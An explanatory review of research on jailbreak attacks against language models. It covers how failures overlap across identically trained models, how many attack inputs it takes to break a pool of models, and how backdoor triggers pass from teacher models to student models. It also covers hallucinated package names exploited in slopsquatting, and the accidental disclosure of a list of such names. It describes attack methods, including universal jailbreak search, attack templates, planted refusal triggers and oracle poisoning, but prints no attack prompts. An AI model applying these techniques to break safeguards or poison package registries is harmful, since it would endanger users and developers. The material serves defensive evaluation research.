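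## Models trained alike that fail on different prompts

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but even models trained on the same data in the same way can fail on different prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found this for jailbreaks in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). Although their models shared many failures, the overlap depended much more on whether two models came from the same pretraining run than on whether they had learned from the same data.

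A *pretraining run* is one complete training of a base model, before the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Each run starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs of the same method end with different weights. Their scores on ordinary tests differ little. In *DataDecide* (2025), a public collection of 1,050 small models, the standard deviation in accuracy between such runs was at most about two percentage points.

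### 150 models and 3,212 prompts

DataDecide covers 25 *data recipes*, each a choice of source texts, filters and mixtures. For every recipe, it includes three complete training runs of a one-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues ran the same safety training twice from each of these 75 base models, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models.

The researchers tested the models on 3,212 prompts from two published test sets, after removing prompts that also appeared in the safety training data. Each prompt disguises a harmful request. Every model answered each prompt 20 times, giving about 9.6 million answers in total, and an automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals.

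For each pair of models, they then calculated the correlation between the two lists of failure rates. The correlation is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on how often the models fail overall. If one model fails half as often as another on every prompt, their correlation is still 1.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would get somewhat different rates and correlate below 1. The researchers removed this effect with a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. It uses each model's *reliability*, ρ, which estimates how well the model's rates would correlate with rates from 20 fresh answers. To find it, they split the 20 answers into two halves and correlated the rates from each half. If the halves correlate at h, then ρ = 2h ÷ (1 + h), which allows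 for each half having only ten answers. The corrected correlation between models a and b is

r ÷ √(ρ_a × ρ_b),

where r is the correlation before correction. Twelve models trained on one recipe had reliabilities of about 0.945. Among them, copies of one pretraining run correlated at 0.930 before correction and 0.930 ÷ 0.945 = 0.984 after it. For different runs, the correction raised the figure from 0.767 to 0.811.

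The correction seems to work well. When the researchers repeated the safety training of these twelve models with the examples in the same order, each new model was almost a duplicate of the old one, and the average correlation between old and new was 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after.

### The run matters more than the data

Across all 25 recipes, copies of one run correlated at 0.984 on average, different runs on the same data at 0.811, and runs on different data at 0.779. Changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three averages were in the same order for every recipe. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

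Even 0.779 is a high correlation. Some prompts get past almost every model and others past hardly any, much as some inputs were hard for most programmers in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. The researchers could remove this common pattern in one of the test sets, whose 1,212 prompts combine 300 harmful requests with 91 *attack templates*, fixed texts that can go around any request. For each model, they estimated how well each template worked in general and how readily the model complied with each request, then subtracted both. This left the part of the failure rate that is specific to a combination of template and request.

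| What the two models share | Pairs | Correlation on all prompts | Correlation after removing template and request effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| The data but not the run | 300 | 0.811 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.365 |

Much of the similarity between runs therefore comes from strong attacks tending to work and weak ones tending to fail. The particular combinations that succeed are much less consistent across runs.

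The data may matter more for how often a model fails. It accounted for 49% of the variation in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. This split is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a second automatic judge, the data's share was only 23% and the run's was 49%.

An automatic judge could also make copies of one run look more alike than they are. The copies write nearly identical answers, so a judge that mislabels one copy's answer will probably mislabel the other's too. To check for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models to 100 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer or how the judge had labelled it. With their labels, the correlation was 0.635 between copies of one run and 0.479 between different runs. These figures are lower than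 the earlier ones because they are based on three answers per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

The difference between them is 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels on the same answers. The interval excludes zero, so the judge's labels did not create the effect on these four models, though they may have exaggerated it.

### Training again from the same starting weights

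The runs in DataDecide differ in both their starting weights and the order of their data. To see whether these differences explain the results, Chang and colleagues trained one base model twice more with its original starting weights and data order. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for ordinary runs on the same data than to the 0.985 for copies of one run. Runs that shared only the starting weights or only the data order correlated no more than runs that shared neither.

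The likely cause is that GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes how the results round. In a separate test with identical settings, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed after the first training step. By the end of training, the distance between each rerun's weights and the original's was about 94% of the distance for a run with a different start.

A developer who has kept the data, code and random seed therefore can't expect to recreate a model's particular failures by training it again. But the reruns cover only one base model, and their small advantage over ordinary runs may not generalize. On harmless prompts, the reruns and the original agreed slightly less than ordinary runs did.

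Each model has an internal signal that affects whether it refuses, and this signal is stronger for some prompts than for others. Differences in its strength on the same prompt seem to account for about half of the difference between runs. For each prompt, the researchers set the signal's strength in one model to match its strength in a model from another run. This closed 49% of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for copies of one run. When they assigned the strengths to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike than before. The experiment covered only three base models, all trained with the same recipe.

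### Many shared failures, few universal ones

Chang and colleagues also looked at failures that happen almost every time. Here, a prompt *reliably breaks* a model if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. On average, about 22% of the prompts, or roughly 690, reliably break a given model.

A prompt that reliably breaks one model also reliably breaks a copy from the same run 75.0% of the time, a model from a different run on the same data 60.9% of the time, and a model trained with another recipe 58.7% of the time. The baseline for the last two figures is 75%, not 100%, because chance alone can push some prompts near the threshold across it.

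Only 0.4% of prompts reliably broke one model but succeeded at most one time in ten on a model trained with a different recipe. An attacker who can try several times may therefore lose little by switching models. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model worked 92% as often against a model from another recipe.

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy found that attacks that software had optimised against particular models transferred poorly among 13 open models. Such attacks may depend more on the details of one model than prompts from a public test set do.

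Despite the large overlap between pairs, very few prompts reliably broke every model.

| Models compared | Prompts that reliably break all of them | Prompts that get past each of them at most one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 copies of one run | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 6 models trained on the same data | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| 75 models, one from each run | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| All 150 models | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The universal set for all 150 models contains about 13 prompts. The last column shows that refusals are no more universal than failures. When one model reliably refuses a prompt, the others rarely all refuse it as reliably.

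Eckhardt and Lee's approach explains how two models can share many failures even when very few prompts break every model. If q(x) is the share of all models that prompt x reliably breaks, the expected share of prompts that reliably break all of k randomly chosen models is the average of q(x)ᵏ over all prompts, or E[qᵏ].

A prompt that reliably breaks 90% of models has an 81% chance of breaking both models in a random pair. That chance falls to 53% for all models in a group of six, and to 0.04% for a group of 75. Such prompts therefore add a lot to the overlap between pairs but almost nothing to the set of prompts that break every model. Even a prompt that breaks 99% of models has only a 22% chance of breaking all 150.

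For models from different recipes, E[q] is about 0.22 and E[q²] is 0.127. Dividing E[q²] by E[q] gives the 58.7% above. A beta distribution for q fitted to these two values predicts an overlap of about 0.6% for 75 models, close to the observed 0.5%, so the small universal set needs no special explanation. The set is still far larger than chance would produce. If models failed independently, the overlap would be only about 0.01% for six models and effectively zero for 150.

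Adding a model to a study can remove prompts from the universal set but cannot add any, so universal sets from studies with different numbers of models are not directly comparable. For example, testing a sixth coding model could shorten the list of 104 package names that five models all invent, but could not lengthen it.

The measurement method also shrinks the universal set. Suppose a prompt gets past each of the 150 models 95% of the time. Each model would still have about a 7.5% chance of refusing three or more times in 20 answers, and one such model is enough to remove the prompt from the set. The chance that the prompt stays in is less than one in 100,000. The 0.4% therefore covers only prompts that work almost every time, and many others could still endanger users of all 150 models.

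### What an audit of one model can get wrong

An auditor who tested one of these models thoroughly would find about 690 prompts that reliably break it. About four in ten of those prompts would not reliably break another model trained on the same data, and only about 2% reliably break all 150 models. It would therefore be a mistake to report all of them as weaknesses of models trained this way.

The auditor could also overlook the importance of that 2%. The results would include all 13 or so universal prompts, since they are in every model's failure set, but nothing would distinguish them from the rest. Sorting the prompts by failure rate would not help much, because many would tie for the highest possible rate. On average, each of the twelve models trained on the main recipe had about 270 prompts (8.5%) that it did not refuse in any of its 20 answers. To find out which of these are universal,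 the auditor would have to test other models.

Rankings of attacks also vary between models trained the same way. Chang and colleagues compared the 91 attack templates by their average success on each model. The most successful template stayed the same in 67% of pairs after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A developer who uses one model to decide which attack to defend against first may therefore choose the wrong one for the next model, even if the training method stays the same.

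Some of this instability is noise, because each template appears in only 5 to 24 prompts and several may be almost equally successful. But even when one template succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than another on one run, the order reversed on a different run 25.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% on a copy of the same run. For gaps of more than 20 points, the figures were 8.9% and 0.05%. Overall, the rankings were fairly similar between runs, with a corrected rank correlation of 0.741.

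Even average failure rates can rank two data recipes wrongly when the comparison uses only one model from each. Such comparisons reversed the order given by the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. The standard error of a single model's average was 3.4 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced the standard error to 2.0 points.

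Two models with similar failure rates may also react differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took one partly trained model and continued its pretraining in six versions, each on a different kind of text. This stage made up about 1% of the training up to that point. One version received ordinary web text and another received text about safety, including critiques of unsafe answers. After identical training to follow instructions, these two scored within about a point of each other on refusals, ability and instruction following, so an auditor testing them at this stage would have had no reason to expect them to diverge later. The researchers then trained both on the same pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The web-text version's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text version's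 by 24.0.

A model's failures can help identify the run that produced it, although they are a poor guide to the failures of other runs. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for its closest match among 75 models with different safety-training orders. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. A customer could in principle use such a test to check whether two products share a base model, but it is much less dependable if the products have had different safety training. When the researchers replaced the safety data, they still matched all twelve models they tested using the full set of prompts, but succeeded only 14% of the time with 50 prompts.

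### How far the results apply

The strong similarity between copies of one run depends on shared safety data. When Chang and colleagues gave one copy different public safety data, the correlation fell from 0.985 to 0.558, well below the 0.814 for different runs with the same safety data. For models that differed in both run and safety data, the correlation was 0.470. Most of the drop occurred on one of the two test sets, and the original safety data had included that set's companion training examples. New safety data may therefore especially change how a model responds to familiar kinds of attack. Companies train their models on different safety data, so comparing models with different safety data is probably closer to the commercial market than comparing runs with identical safety training.

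The judge also overcounted failures. In a check of answers from all 150 models, human labels confirmed only 53% of the answers it counted as failures, although it caught 98% of the real ones. Correcting for this lowers the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The failure sets of individual models are therefore probably too large, and some prompts may appear universal because the judge mistook refusals for failures in every model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found more generally that the accuracy of automatic judges depends on the combination of attack and model, and that many judges did little better than guessing.

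All 150 models also come from one family of small models with the same design. The difference between copies and separate runs appeared at all three sizes tested, from 150 million to one billion parameters, but it did not shrink steadily with size as the researchers had predicted. These sizes are too small to show what happens in the largest commercial models. Repeating the experiment with larger models would be expensive because it requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data. In another project, each run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

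The 58.7% and 0.4% can't serve as estimates for commercial models, because we don't know whether the figures for those models would be higher or lower. Different safety data would tend to make commercial models' failures less alike. But Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, at least on multiple-choice questions.

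## How many attacks it takes to break a group of models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, only about 13 prompts reliably broke all 150 models. An attacker can also combine prompts that each break only some of the models. If two prompts each break 140 of the 150 models and no model resists both, those two prompts are enough, even if no single prompt breaks all 150.

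Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that existing measures do not account for an attacker who prepares a handful of inputs and tries each in turn. The attack success rate is calculated for one model at a time, and transfer measures how a single input works across models. Neither gives the smallest number of inputs needed to break every model in a *model pool*, a group of models evaluated together.

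### Counting the inputs

Their own measure, *systemic adversarial robustness* (SAR), starts from one picture or one harmful request and considers every altered version within a fixed limit. Let C(x′) be the set of models that an altered version x′ breaks. For a pool of M models and a chosen share of the pool,

SAR = (smallest number of altered versions whose sets C(x′) together contain at least that share of the models) ÷ M.

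A model counts as broken if at least one of the versions breaks it. The researchers repeat the calculation for many pictures or requests and average the results. A low average means that a few inputs can break many of the models.

Suppose a pool contains models A, B, C and D, and an attacker has three candidate inputs.

| Input | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | C and D |
| 3 | B and C |

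Any one of these inputs breaks two of the four models, so the SAR for breaking half the pool is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Breaking all four takes inputs 1 and 2, so the SAR is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Breaking three also takes two inputs, because no single input breaks more than two models.

Pools of models with the same individual failure rates can take very different numbers of attacks to break. In each pool below, every model fails on exactly one of four inputs, so auditing the models one at a time would give each a failure rate of 25%.

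| Pool | Input 1 breaks | Input 2 breaks | Input 3 breaks | Input 4 breaks | Inputs needed for all four models | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A, B, C, D | none | none | none | 1 | 0.25 |
| Q | A, B | C, D | none | none | 2 | 0.5 |
| R | A, B | C | D | none | 3 | 0.75 |
| S | A | B | C | D | 4 | 1 |

The number of models that the best single input breaks doesn't determine how many inputs it takes to break a pool either. The best input breaks two models in each of pools Q and R, but an attacker needs two inputs to break Q and three to break R.

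The lowest possible SAR is 1 ÷ M, so values for pools of different sizes are hard to compare. If no collection of inputs reaches the target, the SAR is defined as 1, the same as if every model needed its own input. One model that nobody can break therefore gives a pool the best possible score for full coverage, even if a single input breaks all the others, so it helps to calculate the SAR for several shares of the pool.

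### Set cover and the greedy estimate

The *set cover* problem is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the models, and each set contains the models that one input breaks. Finding an exact solution is very hard when there are many items, but eight models have only 256 possible subsets, so a computer could solve the problem easily if it had a complete list of attacks. No such list exists, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and researchers can learn which models an input breaks only by trying it.

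Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a *greedy* estimate. They run an automated search for an input that breaks as many models as possible. They record that input, set aside the models it broke and repeat the search on the rest until they reach the target. If a joint search breaks none of the remaining models, they attack them one at a time and drop those they can't break.

This procedure can use more inputs than necessary. In the example with three inputs, each input breaks two models, so the search might start with input 3, which breaks B and C. No single input breaks both A and D, so the search then needs two more inputs, for a total of three when two would have been enough.

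The researchers prove a limit on this kind of error. Let k* be the true smallest number of inputs, k the greedy estimate and τ the number of models to break. Suppose that at every step the search finds an input that breaks at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible input would break. Then

k* ≤ k ≤ (1 + ln τ ÷ α) × k*.

The estimate can't be too low, because the researchers have k inputs that together break every model, but it can be much too high. For eight models and a perfect search (α = 1), the estimate can be up to 1 + ln 8, or about 3.1, times the true number, so an estimate of four inputs guarantees only that the true number is at least two. If the search is half as good as the best possible one (α = 0.5), the factor is about 5.2, and an estimate of four is compatible with a single input that breaks all eight models.

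In practice nobody knows α, since measuring it would require knowing the best possible attack. The theorem, which the paper calls "a decomposition rather than a certificate", limits the error from choosing inputs greedily but not the error from attacks the search misses. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that a pool is easy to break, but a high one may only mean that the search was poor. Comparing two pools is fair only if the search works about equally well on both.

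### Twenty digit classifiers

The first experiments used three pools of 20 handwritten-digit classifiers. In the least diverse pool, the classifiers differed only in their random starting weights. In the next, they also differed in their training samples and settings, and in the most diverse, they differed in architecture as well. Breaking the most diverse pool took the largest number of distinct changes to the images, even when the researchers allowed larger changes.

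Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the individual classifiers in these pools as similarly robust. However, the most diverse pool was also the most accurate (99.2%, against 98.0% and 98.3%), and 16 of its classifiers used a different kind of network from those in the other two pools. If these networks are individually harder to fool, that would also raise the number of changes an attacker needs.

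In the second experiment, all 20 classifiers in the most diverse pool trained further on 240,000 additional images of digits, labelled by a common teacher, which was a larger network. As the training went on, the number of changes needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially because the same changes now fooled more of the classifiers. The attack success rate against individual classifiers hardly moved. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a pool can become more fragile in a way that single-model audits don't detect.

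The result is weaker evidence that the teacher made the classifiers alike, because they also trained on the same 240,000 images, whereas before they had learned from different samples. The teacher was right on 99.5% of ordinary test images, so most of its labels were probably correct. Networks that learn from similar pictures tend to pick up the same fragile patterns, so classifiers trained on the same images with human labels might have been equally alike. The researchers did not train such a group for comparison.

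### Language models with common teachers

To test language models, the researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public test set, generated attacks with automated searches, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. One pool contained five of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Meta's Llama models. Another contained eight models from five developers. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on *reasoning traces*, which are worked answers written by another model. The traces came first from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Anthropic's Claude Opus.

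The table gives the average number of inputs per request, calculated where necessary from the SAR values in the paper.

| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 traces | After Claude Opus traces as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, break all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, break six | 3.50 | 2.42 | 2.23 |
| Eight models, break four | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, break all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
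| Six models, break five | 2.31 | 2.18 | 1.25 |
| Six models, break three | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Every figure falls at every step, but by different amounts in the two pools. The DeepSeek traces lowered the number of inputs needed to break all eight models by 25%, and the Claude traces lowered it by another 6%. For the pool of six models, the DeepSeek traces lowered the number by 6% and the Claude traces by another 44%. The results table has no confidence intervals, so the falls of 6% could be due to chance.

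Breaking half of the six models took little more than one input from the start. That number can't drop below one, so training could hardly lower it. The last models to break take more inputs each. In the original pool of eight, breaking six models took 3.5 inputs on average and breaking all eight took 5.4, almost one extra input for each of the last two.

The paper is inconsistent about some details. It gives the Claude version as Opus 4.5 in some places and 4.6 in others, and its settings table lists 25 requests from a different test set. It also describes some of the models as community versions whose training data is only attributed to Claude.

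### Did the common teachers cause the fall?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that training models on a common teacher's outputs creates shared weaknesses. But the attacker may also have needed fewer inputs because each model became easier to break individually. A weaker model is more likely to fail on an input aimed at the others, so the attacker needs fewer inputs even if the models inherited no weaknesses from a teacher.

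The paper reports how much individual models weakened for only one pool, a separate set of ten small models. After these models were trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces, the SAR for 85% of the pool had fallen by 15.0%, and individual robustness, the share of attacks that fail against a single model, had fallen by 5.3%. The SAR also started to fall earlier. The researchers take these results as a sign that the SAR detects a danger to the pool that individual robustness understates.

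The two percentages are hard to compare, however, because a small change in one model can have a large effect on the SAR. Suppose one input breaks seven of eight models and the search finds no input that breaks the eighth. The request is then defined to score 1, the same as if it had taken eight inputs. If further training makes the eighth model breakable, two inputs are enough. If this happened on a tenth of requests, the average number of inputs would fall by 0.6, while the average attack success rate would rise by only 1.25 percentage points. This could happen without the models gaining any new shared weakness.

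It is unclear whether the published averages follow this rule. Some captions call the values "singleton-completed", which may mean that each unbroken model counts as one extra input. If so, the average in this example would not change. Nobody can work out how much of the fall individual weakening explains without figures for it in the pools of six and eight models.

Further training can weaken a model's refusals, whoever wrote the training data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while performance on ordinary tasks declined much less. The models still recognised harmful requests internally, but a tendency to comply overrode the refusal in the last layers. This happened in several model families, so the models in a pool could lose their refusals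 in much the same way even without a common teacher. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds training data for reasoning models, found that training on reasoning traces also weakened the existing safety training of Qwen models.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this explanation quite well. The pool of six, which started from base models with no safety training to lose, hardly changed. The pool of eight became much easier to break, and it started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason. The large drop among the six models after the Claude traces is harder to explain this way, unless the DeepSeek traces had first taught them to refuse some requests.

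### The missing comparison

A direct test would be to train two copies of the pool on the same prompts, one with a single teacher's answers and the other with answers from different teachers or from people. If the common teacher matters, it should take fewer inputs to break the first copy than the second. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes this comparison.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied *backdoors*, hidden triggers that someone plants during training. Their teacher models gave a fixed refusal to harmless requests that contained a rare two-letter string. The researchers trained smaller student models on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. Some students learned from the teacher. They trained the others on the same prompts with human-written answers, using the fixed refusal instead wherever the string appeared.

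The table shows how specifically the students reacted to the string, measured as their refusal rate with the string minus their average refusal rate with six other strings. A value of 0 means no special reaction, and 1 is the maximum.

| Student | String at the end, with teacher | String at the end, no teacher | String at a random place, with teacher | String at a random place, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
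| Llama | 0.910 | 0.886 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma | 0.805 | 0.771 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | 0.513 | 0.013 | −0.026 | −0.012 |

When the string came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. If the experiment had not included students trained without a teacher, the backdoor would have appeared to come from the teacher. But the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed the teacher, and so did the Llama and Gemma students when the string appeared at a random place. Students therefore inherit a failure from the teacher in some cases and learn it from the data in others.

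Students do not copy their teacher's failures exactly. The Gemma teachers reacted to the string anywhere in the prompt, but students whose training prompts had it only at the end reacted to it only in that position.

The training method also affects how much a student inherits. According to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students that learned only from a teacher's text inherited little of a planted refusal that the teacher showed almost every time. Students that learned to match the teacher's next-word probabilities could inherit much more. The language models in the SAR experiments learned from text, so they may not have picked up many of their teachers' rarer failures.

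The best evidence that distillation has a real effect is the experiment by Angell and colleagues, where it made jailbreaks transfer more often from student to teacher. They included some of the student's own refusals in the training data to preserve its safety training. The teacher did not change during the experiment, so a weaker teacher can't explain the rise. Two students that become more like the same teacher should also become more like each other, but Angell and colleagues did not test this. In their control runs, distillation between two models of the same family barely changed how similar the two were, perhaps because such models already have much in common.

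### Other searches

Because the greedy estimate depends on the search, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated their comparisons with three other searches. The results all point in the same direction, but the appendix shows them only as graphs. One search differs from the main one only in its starting material, so it is not a fully independent check. Another covers only the DeepSeek-R1 step for the six models. The third compares eight models with versions attributed to Claude, using 25 requests for the originals and 22 for the versions. The researchers selected the two sets separately, so some of the difference may come from the requests.

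The theorem can't establish which pool takes more inputs to break. Even with a perfect search, an estimated average of 5.408 inputs for the original eight models guarantees only that the true average is at least about 1.8, well below the estimate of 3.824 for the same pool after both rounds of training. Ranking the pools therefore requires assuming that the search misses about as much before training as after it. Agreement between different searches makes this assumption more plausible.

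### A map of failures

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares models by the kinds of prompt on which they fail. It divides prompts into a 25 × 25 grid according to two features of their wording, one of which is how indirectly they make a request. For each model, an automated search looked for prompts in every region of the grid and kept the one in each region that led to the most harmful answer.

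They compared five models this way, three from Anthropic, one from Meta and one from Mistral. The Jaccard similarity between the regions filled for two models ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 and was highest for the Meta and Mistral models. The Anthropic models had similarities of 0.48 to 0.55 with one another, no higher than with the other companies' models. The two Anthropic models compared on invented package names also had unusually little in common.

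These similarities probably overstate how much the models share. They include every region in which the search stored a prompt, even some where the answer was not very harmful. A search that favours certain kinds of prompt will also tend to fill the same regions whichever model it is testing. On average, the search filled less than 30% of the grid for each model. The paper reports how many regions the search exploited in each number of models, from none to all five, but these counts add up to only 489 of the 625 regions, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of failures is universal.

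In a longer test of three other models, Munshi and colleagues found harmful answers in 94% of the regions they filled for Meta's Llama-3-8B, but found none above their threshold for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. If a search can't break GPT-5-Mini, any pool that includes it has an SAR of 1 for full coverage, no matter how many weaknesses the other models share.

All five models can fail in the same region without sharing a failure, because the search may have used a different prompt for each model. Testers can use the region to decide where to look, but they can't tell from it whether one attack would break all five. They could find out by trying each stored prompt on the other four models. In an average run, the search stored about 730 prompts for the five models combined, so this would take around 2,900 queries, compared with the 15,000 allowed for the search itself. The results would also show the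 smallest number of stored prompts needed to break all five.

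## Disclosing the list of invented package names

Anyone checking the finding that five models all invented the same 104 package names would want to see the names, but publishing them would also give attackers a list of targets.

The prompts and Churilov's code are public, so an attacker can produce a similar list for about $1,160 even if the original is withheld. Withholding it mainly stops an unknown number of people who would register names from a published list but wouldn't pay to find them.

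### Who can make a name harmless

A registry can do the most because it can block a name for everyone. If PyPI refuses a name, nobody can publish a package under it, and an install command with that name fails whichever model wrote it. According to PyPI's help page, quoted by a participant in *PEP 752*, a forum thread about reserving groups of names, PyPI refuses names that match a module in Python's standard library, names too similar to an existing project, and names its administrators have prohibited. One prohibited name is `requirements.txt`. People sometimes leave out the `-r` when typing `pip install -r requirements.txt`, and the installer then looks for a package with that name. PyPI could also prohibit names that models invent.

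Registries often act only after someone reports a problem. In June and July 2025, a spam campaign used more than 250 new accounts to publish 1,525 empty projects on PyPI. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), the administrators first heard of it on 8 July, from a user whose AI model had recommended a project that did not exist. By then 1,497 of the projects were online, the oldest for twelve days. PyPI removed them all, disabled the accounts and stopped accepting addresses from the email provider the spammers had used. The projects contained no code, but PyPI thought the campaign might have been a rehearsal for an attack.

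A model developer can correct only its own model. When Spracklen and colleagues tried to correct a model in 2024, its score on programming problems fell by half. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a later paper from Spracklen's group, describes a more careful method. The model answers a prompt, and software checks every package name in the answer against a list of PyPI packages. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely. The researchers also reword the prompts repeatedly so that the model can't just memorise the right answers.

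This cut one DeepSeek model's rate of invented names from 21.2% to 2.6%, and its average score on coding tests rose slightly. A larger DeepSeek model's rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but it lost four points on the coding tests. The test prompts were variations on 20 that the researchers had chosen because they provoked many invented names, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

The method depends on a clean registry. If an attacker registers an invented name before training starts, the software counts it as real and the training teaches the model to recommend it. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this oracle poisoning and advises developers to use an audited package list. *PackMonitor* (2026) intervenes while the model is writing its answer, to stop it from naming packages that don't exist. This doesn't cover an invented name that an attacker has already registered, because that package now exists.

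Users who look up a package before installing it have the same problem. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) adds that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a GitHub page, which may fool even a careful programmer. Some security tools examine what a package does instead of whether it exists. For example, Socket's product flags install scripts and deliberately obscured code, according to *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025).

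Attackers can adapt to such tools. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a campaign that published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours under plausible-sounding names. The packages needed no install script because their code ran when a program imported them, so a tool that looked only for install scripts would have missed them.

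Installers could warn about suspicious names by default, but a participant in the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI* objects that the maintainers would have to deal with false alarms. The participant also points out that many programmers now use installers other than pip, Python's standard one.

### A disclosure that went wrong

Churilov sent the list to PyPI Security and Socket on 29 April 2026. npm offered no suitable channel, so no one who could block the npm names received it. Socket could review those names and warn its customers, but it doesn't run the npm registry. The plan was to give the recipients time in private before anything became public, and that period lasted one day.

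| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Churilov sends the list to PyPI Security and Socket |
| 30 April | Churilov uploads the full list to a public code repository by mistake, and a copy goes into an open research archive |
| 16 May | Version 1 of the paper prints ten invented names |
| 11 June | Version 2 prints more |
| 23 July | Churilov notices the mistake and informs Socket |
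| 26 July | Someone else makes a public copy of the repository, including the list |
| August | The list disappears from the current version of the repository but stays in its history and in the archive |
| 7 November | Churilov deletes the list from the history, restricts the archived files and informs PyPI Security |

The list was public for 191 days, including 107 days after Churilov noticed this. A code repository keeps every earlier version of its files, so a deleted file remains in the repository's history. The public copy dates from three days after the discovery and still contains the list. It would not have included the list if Churilov had cleaned the repository on 23 July.

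More than six months after the exposure began, Churilov reported it to PyPI Security, which could have blocked the Python names. The list was still online on 6 October, when Churilov (2026) presented the study at a conference.

Both recipients reviewed the list. Besides the four Ember names, Socket ruled out two npm names because one belonged to a published package and npm was holding the other with a placeholder. PyPI Security counted 41 open names, which means its rules already blocked more than 60% of the Python names.

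Churilov now treats the list as public but does not repeat it. The current version of the paper gives only totals and categories, except for names that no outsider can register. Earlier versions printed 18 names from the list, 13 of which are still among the 104. Verified researchers can ask Churilov for the models' raw answers. Earlier versions incorrectly stated that these answers were in an archive with controlled access.

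### Whether exposure led to registrations

The accident allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. If it does, people should register exposed names more often than similar names that stayed private. The main comparison was between the exposed names and the 128 names that exactly four of the five models had invented, all of which had stayed private. Matching by length and by how often the models produced each name left 87 exposed names and 101 private ones. Churilov chose this design before looking up any of the names and counted registrations up to 7 November.

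| Names | Number | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, matched | 87 | 0 | 0% |
| Private, invented by four models, matched | 101 | 2 | 2.0% |
| All exposed names | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| – printed in the paper | 13 | 1 | 7.7% |
| – only in the uploaded list | 91 | 0 | 0% |
| All private names | 2,178 | 24 | 1.1% |

Publication may still be unsafe, because registrations are so rare that a test of this size can reliably detect only a very large effect. If people had registered one of the 101 private names, the difference would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if they had also registered at least seven of the 87 exposed names. Churilov calculates that the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

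Smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. If publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, the chance of finding no registrations among 87 names would have been 0.98⁸⁷, or about 17%. If it had tripled the rate, the chance would have been about 7%. Churilov's 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points, and an increase of 2.5 points would more than triple a rate of 1%.

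These calculations also treat each registration as a separate event, but one attacker who found the list could register every open name on it within hours. The campaign that Loupia describes published several times as many packages in two days. The main danger of publishing a list may therefore be a small chance that someone uses all of it. The experiment provides very little evidence about that chance because it followed only one list for about six months.

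Few people may have noticed the list. It was in a folder of a little-known repository, and the archived copy had 20 downloads. A list in a news report would attract far more attention. The 13 names printed in the paper were probably the most visible, and one of them was the only exposed name that anyone registered. This happened 47 days after it appeared in print, and the package was empty. One registration among 13 names is too little evidence for a conclusion, but it gives no reason to think that printing names is harmless.

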